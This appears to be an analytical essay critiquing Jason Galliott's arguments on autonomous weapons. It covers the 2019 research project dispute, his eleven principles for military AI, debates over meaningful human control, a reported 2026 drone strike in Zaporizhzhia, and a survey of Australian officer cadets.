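Galliott and Scholz cite the letter that Walsh and other experts sent to Malcolm Turnbull in November 2017. It urged Australia to take a stand against "weaponizing AI", from which Galliott and Scholz inferred that the signatories apparently wanted a complete ban on AI in weapons. The phrase supports that reading, but in another line they quote, the signatories object that machines would determine "who lives and dies", and Computerworld describes the letter as aimed at weapons that remove meaningful human control over selecting targets and using lethal force.

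In spring 2018, before Galliott and Scholz's article came out, Walsh said there were "plenty of good applications for AI, even in a military setting", and gave the example of a robot that clears minefields (Defence Connect, *AI and robotics researchers drop university boycott*).

Other campaigners make much the same distinction. Beck, Beenes and Kayser (2020), in *Conflicted Intelligence*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describe autonomous take-off, navigation and refuelling as less controversial. PAX helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. SafeGround even approves of a project to build software that advises drone operators on the legal and ethical aspects of a strike. Such software would be fairly close to MinAI, although the operator could ignore its advice.

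A ban drawn along that line would not apply to MinAI. In 2022 Galliott and colleagues nevertheless called MinAI an "architecture" for autonomous weapons. Although this label was new, their example was still software that cancels an attack ordered by a human, and they contrasted it with a weapon that actively selects targets.

Engineers could also add MinAI to a weapon that does choose its own targets. The weapon might then spare a marked ambulance. That would be useful, but the weapon would still have to choose among unmarked people and vehicles, and MinAI would not help it do that well. To defend such weapons, Galliott has to rely on his separate claims about their accuracy and about the harm a ban would do.

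A treaty clause against "AI in targeting" could accidentally prohibit MinAI. Drafters could avoid this by exempting software that can only cancel an attack.

### The quarrel over the 2019 project

Galliott and Liivoja jointly led the five-year, A$9 million project of 2019. In the University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019), Liivoja said the research would clarify the legal and ethical limits on autonomous systems and how autonomy could help armed forces obey the law. A government-backed research centre for trusted autonomous systems helped fund the project, and the two universities together contributed A$3.5 million. By 2020, Scholz, a co-author of Galliott's, was the centre's chief executive.

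The researchers planned to survey military personnel, set up an advisory board on ethics, and bring ethicists and lawyers together with the engineers designing the weapons. One practical question was whether the screen in a tank should show a percentage or a green box when software identifies an armed person. Galliott worried about automation bias, in which soldiers simply shoot at whatever the software suggests. He also wanted to explore software that could recognise ambulances and hospitals and alert soldiers to them.

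Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told Computerworld that the announcement had "shocked" the group. She called the research "doomed" because many AI experts thought nobody would ever be able to program ethics and the laws of war into machines. This is a serious objection to MaxAI, but a much weaker one to research on what a soldier's screen should show.

Walsh said he was "severely disappointed" that his university was spending so much on this part of the problem. He argued that autonomous weapons would carry out any order, "however evil it was", and would turn up on the black market. The project could not solve that problem, since terrorists would not have to use the Australian software.

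Galliott replied that the backlash came from a small group of "absolute pacifist peaceniks". This was unfair to Walsh, who had publicly supported military robots for clearing mines. Opposition was also not confined to a fringe. In an Ipsos poll in December 2018, 59 per cent of Australians opposed lethal autonomous weapons and only 15 per cent supported them. Galliott's better argument was that a ban would never happen, so it made more sense to work with the people developing the technology. His prediction has held up so far, but people can help improve a weapon's design while still wanting a treaty.

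Beck and colleagues had a different worry, that the project appeared to legitimise autonomous weapons. They quote its lead researcher, whom they do not name, as wanting to convince people that the weapons are "a force for good". If the quotation is accurate, part of the project's conclusion was decided before the research began.

UNSW's A$4 million contract for the ethics half of the project ended in February 2021 with three years left to run, according to The Canberra Times' *Killer robots spark row between uni, defence over academic freedom*. UNSW said it and the research centre had agreed to end the contract. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that, before that, someone had made a formal complaint about attempts to limit academic freedom.

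A survey of trainee officers was reportedly one source of friction. Most of them were reluctant to deploy alongside the robots with the most independence in using force. The newspaper could not establish the full background, so its report does not show that Defence ended the contract because of the survey. The legal half seems to have continued, as the University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems* lists an end date of June 2024.

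UNSW later returned to the field with a different funder, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. UNSW (2025) announced a contract for work on benchmarks that measure how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult situations. Regulators would need benchmarks like these to certify a weapon.

### The eleven principles

In 2022 Galliott and colleagues put forward eleven principles for military AI. They adapted them from the ethical codes of technology companies and from five principles that the US Department of Defense had adopted in 2020. The eleven fall roughly into four groups:

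- Legitimacy and cooperation: society should accept the system, it should comply with national law, and allied forces should be able to recognise it and work with it.
- Explanation and responsibility: armed forces should be able to justify and explain the system's decisions, and should operate it within a system of human control and accountability.
- Design and testing: developers should consider ethics from the start, avoid unjust bias, obtain certification that the system is safe and secure, and prepare for malfunctions.
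- People and surroundings: the system should allow military personnel to flourish, and should limit damage to the environment and to cultural sites.

The principles on design and testing are the most useful to an engineer. Galliott and colleagues warn, for example, that facial recognition software trained mostly on light-skinned people could misidentify others as combatants. In case a system malfunctions, they suggest a way to shut it down remotely or to cut off the part that fires the weapon.

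They then test MinAI against the principles and claim that, because it would track its own reliability and people's input, it would be "involved only in justified uses". This doesn't follow, because an attack can be perfectly recorded and still be unjust. They are more careful in the next paragraph, where they accept that using force through a MinAI weapon would not always be the most ethical option.

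Galliott and colleagues call the principles necessary but not sufficient, and identify three risks. A principle may be too vague to guide a decision. Two principles may conflict, as when something that helps soldiers flourish uses up natural resources. They suggest using just war theory or the laws of war to settle such conflicts. The third risk is that nobody enforces the principles, which would leave governments and companies free to advertise their ethics without changing what they do.

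They propose a group of independent experts to address the last risk. These experts would often work with classified material and publish only heavily redacted reports, but Galliott and colleagues think well-designed audits could still be effective. They cite Google's AI ethics board, which collapsed after little more than a week amid a public row. They take the media coverage and stock-market fluctuations that followed as a sign that expert groups can influence even a giant company. The example is odd because the board had hardly begun to oversee anything and Google had not replaced it.

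A defence ministry has no share price, and the public cannot protest about findings it does not see. A centre inside the Australian Department of Defence develops ways to check that staff follow the AI policy, while parliamentary committees and the auditor-general provide outside scrutiny. None of these is the specialist independent panel that Galliott and colleagues have in mind. Galliott and colleagues do not explain who would appoint the panel's members or what would happen if a government ignored the panel.

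## Where human control lies

Galliott thinks control of an autonomous weapon is shared by the programmers and engineers who build it, the commander who sends it out and the government that decides to have it. So he does not insist that anyone approve, or even watch, each attack. Many of his opponents do, because they doubt that decisions made years earlier amount to control over a killing.

### The sentry gun in Korea

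In 2015 Galliott claimed that "no robot can really kill without human intervention". Walsh replied in The Conversation that this was false, citing the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. He wrote that in automatic mode the gun can identify and kill people up to four kilometres away, and that it tracks anyone who enters the zone and shoots them unless they clearly raise their hands. He did not report that it had ever killed anyone in that mode.

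Galliott and Walsh hardly disagree about how such a gun works. In the same article Galliott accepted that people don't necessarily need to oversee a lethal system while it is in use. But by "human intervention" Walsh means something a person does between the gun detecting a target and firing, while Galliott means any human contribution, including those of the people who design the weapon and the commander, armed force and government that choose to use it.

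The claim is true in Galliott's sense, but it is true of every weapon, since people also design and bury landmines. It therefore can't show that autonomous weapons need no special rules, and the signatories of the open letter obviously weren't worried that the weapons would lack human builders. Walsh has the stronger argument here. Galliott's point still holds for blame. If the sentry gun shoots a farmer, the people who built it and switched it on cannot excuse themselves by saying that the gun decided.

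Galliott was confident that this would always be so. He said nobody would ever build a robot too autonomous for any human to be held responsible for what it does, but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. He dismissed the possibility too quickly, because engineers now train much targeting software on examples instead of writing out every rule. They may therefore fail to predict what the software will do, even though it is nothing like a thinking robot.

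By 2019, Galliott was instead describing human control as distant. Computerworld reported that the Australian military had an "unwritten policy" of keeping a human in the loop, and Galliott commented that "it comes in degrees". He said that the point of using robots in autonomous mode was to avoid overseeing every action, so the human involved would be "very distant from any effect", though there would "always be a human somewhere in the loop". He also said that programmers would bear some of the responsibility, since they inevitably bring their own ethics to what they code.

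This stretches the phrase "in the loop" a long way. If a programmer who left the company three years ago counts, then every weapon has a human in the loop, and a government's promise to keep one there would not rule out any weapon.

It is reasonable to treat human control as a matter of degree, as the philosopher Seumas Miller also does. He argues that even weapons whose self-learning makes them unpredictable could be morally acceptable under some restricted conditions. The law could still set a minimum level of control, just as it sets an alcohol limit for drivers even though drunkenness comes in degrees.

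### Influence beforehand and records afterwards

Galliott's view appears most fully in two of the eleven principles of 2022. Principle IV requires that people can justify and explain a weapon's decisions. To that end, Galliott and colleagues want humans to have "at least an indirect, asynchronous influence" over what the weapon does. "Asynchronous" means the influence can come at a different time from the attack. For example, a commander might restrict the search area before launch, or engineers might retrain the software after a mistake.

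Weapons that operate without oversight must also come with a record of their reliability, a way to understand their past behaviour and predict their future behaviour, and a log of human input, including the data engineers used for training.

Principle V makes everyone involved in deploying and running the system accountable for their part. Investigators must always be able to review the decision to use the weapon and the chain of responsibility behind it. But the principle requires this "without necessarily calling for a human to be in or on the loop" when the weapon uses lethal force. On their own, the two principles would permit a weapon that nobody can stop once it is on its way.

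Galliott and colleagues compare the weapon to a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. Nobody can sensibly blame the car, so the blame has to go to people. They likewise treat the unpredictability of AI as a set of "calculated risks" that makers and users deliberately take on. This is one of the better ideas in the paper, because a commander who sends out a weapon he doesn't understand cannot then use its unexpected behavior as an excuse. But somebody must actually have calculated the risk, which is difficult for a new weapon in a town where nobody has tested it.

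*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that AI can leave a detailed record of the information it processed and the options it rejected. Stress and fear distort a soldier's memory of the same events. On this view, the record gives investigators evidence against a commander rather than excusing him. But it is useful only after the attack, and only if the armed force grants access to it.

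### Many hands and no hands

Ethicists speak of a "problem of many hands" when so many people contributed to a harm that responsibility is hard to divide among them. Galliott and colleagues fear that autonomous weapons could turn this into a problem of "no hands". If nobody has written down what ethical design requires, nobody can be held to account for a badly designed weapon.

An accident they cite in support of a different principle illustrates the difficulty. In October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 14 during a training exercise. The gun had jammed, and shortly after technicians repaired it and cleared it to fire again, it swung round and shot along the line of neighbouring guns. In its report, the army blamed a sheared pin the size of a matchstick and alleged that the manufacturer had kept the fault secret. Others blamed the army's training and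 safety procedures.

That gun had no modern AI. With software that learns, the original mistake may also have been made much earlier. Responsible Statecraft quotes the law professor Laurie Blank on "temporal accountability collapse", in which classification errors happen while engineers are training the model, years before a strike, and by the time someone dies it is hard to trace the death back to those errors.

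Galliott proposes giving explicit duties to everyone in the chain, including programmers, training officers and quality-assurance staff as well as commanders. This would help when people failed because nobody had told them what to do, but less when everyone did what was required and the weapon still killed the wrong person. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a paper from the US Naval Academy, proposes a form of collective responsibility for such cases. A state might then owe the victims an explanation and compensation even if no single engineer was at fault, though officials could also use collective blame to protect an engineer who was at fault.

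Galliott and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this. Earlier in the same paper, they draw on MacIntosh to list the "distribution of responsibility and guilt" among the considerations that could make autonomous weapons morally obligatory. Spreading guilt may help a soldier who would otherwise carry it alone, but it also makes "no hands" more likely, and they don't explain how armed forces could spread guilt while avoiding that outcome.

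### The demand for control over each attack

The demand for "meaningful human control" goes further than this. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, director of the organisation Article 36, developed the idea for diplomats in April 2016 in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36 with arguing that international law should require such control "over individual attacks".

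Good programming and honest records would not satisfy that demand. The argument for it is that circumstances can change after a commander approves a mission. An ambulance may park beside the target an hour later, which a programmer in another country could not have known, so somebody has to judge whether the attack is still proportionate at the time it happens.

*Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, notes that the Group of Governmental Experts agreed in August 2018 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but international consensus went no further.

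Governments have since been more specific. Zamani's essay for the Lieber Institute lists six abilities that people should keep, according to states' submissions in a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General:

- having enough information about the weapon and the situation
- exercising the judgment that humanitarian law requires
- limiting the weapon's tasks and targets
- limiting how long, where and on what scale it operates
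- changing its mission
- interrupting it or switching it off

A commander could do much of this before launch and then leave the weapon alone. Changing or interrupting a mission already under way requires a working connection to the weapon. A treaty built on this list would not require human approval of every shot, but it would require clearly more than Galliott does. Peter Asaro, a philosopher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, says commanders should have to demonstrate that they can control a system before they take it to war, a test that both sides might accept.

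Zamani doubts that meaningful human control can work as a battlefield standard because remote links fail, as they often did with Russia's Uran-9 combat robot in Syria. He would rather secure human authority through design rules and Article 36 reviews, which is close to Galliott's position. But an unreliable link is also a reason to make a weapon abandon its attack when the link drops.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

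The Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is a hard case for everyone in this dispute. Two Russian exile outlets summarised the New York Times report of 24 August. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, which transmitted no radio signals and carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian officials said the drone's computer memory was unencrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it used to navigate and the kinds of target its makers had trained it to attack.

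Investigators believe that operators had chosen the petrol station itself, not just the area, and that the software was probably looking for a propane tank there. The drone apparently never reached one. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get around a building and exploded near the station. The Times photographed the computers in two similar drones, but its article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians.

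The label "fully autonomous" in Ruberry's (2026) *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* obscures how much people had decided. There was plenty of human intervention in Galliott's sense, since somebody picked a petrol station in a city and somebody trained the software to look for fuel tanks. Those two decisions would deserve scrutiny even if a pilot had steered the drone all the way. But there was no intervention in Walsh's sense during the last stretch of the flight, because nobody could see who was standing nearby or call off a drone that had no antenna.

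The strike also shows that the demand for control over individual attacks is ambiguous. People chose to strike the station but not which tank to hit, so campaigners would have to say which of these choices they mean by the "attack". A rule that people must be able to interrupt a weapon would avoid this problem. It would also have forbidden this drone as the investigators describe it, whereas Principles IV and V might not have.

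Galliott's approach directs attention to the right people here, but it depends on armed forces being willing to investigate themselves. The unencrypted memory was a kind of record that showed what the software was searching for, but not who had ordered the mission. Russia would have to identify that person and hold them to account.

Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, a civilian computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. The company said it doesn't sell the part in Russia and cannot trace every resale. Galliott and colleagues extend moral responsibility to the people behind "every design input and keystroke". That goes too far unless responsibility also depends on what those people could have foreseen and prevented.

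### What Australian officer cadets thought

Officers may one day have to command such weapons, and in early 2019 Galliott's group surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Nearly all were between 18 and 24. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report how willing they were to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". A companion article, Galliott and Wyatt (2021), *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*, describes the four levels of autonomy for these potentially lethal robots:

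1. A human operator has to control every function.
2. Human operators are in control, but the robot can perform some preprogrammed functions independently.
3. The robot can make preprogrammed decisions about how to use force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight.
4. The robot can imitate human-level decision-making, set and complete its own tasks in any environment without human input, and learn from its mistakes.

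Only 3.3 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling at the first level, and 6 per cent at the second. At the third, 51.7 per cent were still willing or somewhat willing. Willingness fell again at the fourth level, and Galliott and Wyatt say this was the only level at which a majority would not deploy. In their conclusion they call this a "significant majority", and The Canberra Times repeated that most were unwilling.

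Galliott and Wyatt's own figures don't support this. At the fourth level, 41.9 per cent of Navy, 48.2 per cent of Army and 50 per cent of Air Force respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. No service exceeds half, so the overall figure can't either, and weighting the three by size puts it at about 47 per cent. Galliott and Wyatt may have added in the respondents who were unsure, although these cadets had not refused to deploy. In a note on the third level, they count unsure Army cadets among the 52 per cent who "expressed discomfort".

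Galliott and Wyatt treat the third level as semi-autonomous, but a robot that uses force without direct oversight already fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The Zaporizhzhia drone is much closer to this level than to the fourth, which adds human-level decisions, self-chosen tasks, operation in any environment and continued learning. Because the fourth level adds all of these together, we can't tell from the survey which of them put the cadets off.

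The cadets also rated 13 possible risks. More than 86 per cent considered the accuracy of targeting important, compared with 83 per cent for safety, 75.5 per cent for loss of human control and 59.4 per cent for problems of accountability. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that the cadets worried more about robots going rogue than about who would answer for them. Those priorities fit poorly with principle V, which provides for accountability without requiring anyone to control the weapon when it fires.

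Between 83 and 89 per cent of cadets rated protecting Australian forces, allies and civilians as an important benefit, but fewer than 12 per cent said the same of reducing harm to enemy combatants. Galliott and Wyatt rightly call this a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. They also want officer training to accustom cadets to autonomous systems, and small units to try the systems in war games and exercises. This would be useful if it taught officers when to distrust a robot. But anyone who designs the training simply to make cadets more willing to use these systems is assuming that their reluctance was a mistake.

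In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, a chapter in Galliott's 2021 book, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka interpret what seems to be the same survey more positively. They conclude that cadets are open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". Both interpretations are possible because so many answers fell in the middle.

The survey is useful evidence about trust because its respondents were future officers rather than civilians, and their willingness dropped as the robot's independence grew. It is weaker evidence about what causes trust. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes an experiment at two American war colleges in October 2023 that randomly varied nine features of a military AI system, which is a better way to find out which of them affect trust. Wording can also change survey answers greatly. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 American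 study by Michael Horowitz in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48 to 27 per cent if the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones.

None of this can establish whether it is right to use a weapon without a person in or on the loop. Cadets might trust a robot that kills too many civilians, or refuse to work with one that would spare civilians. The polls that campaigners cite against killer robots have the same limitation, but campaigners have a legal reason to cite them, because under the Martens Clause "the dictates of public conscience" count where no treaty covers a weapon. The survey covered eight hundred trainee officers, who do not represent the public, and did not include the people most at risk from these weapons.
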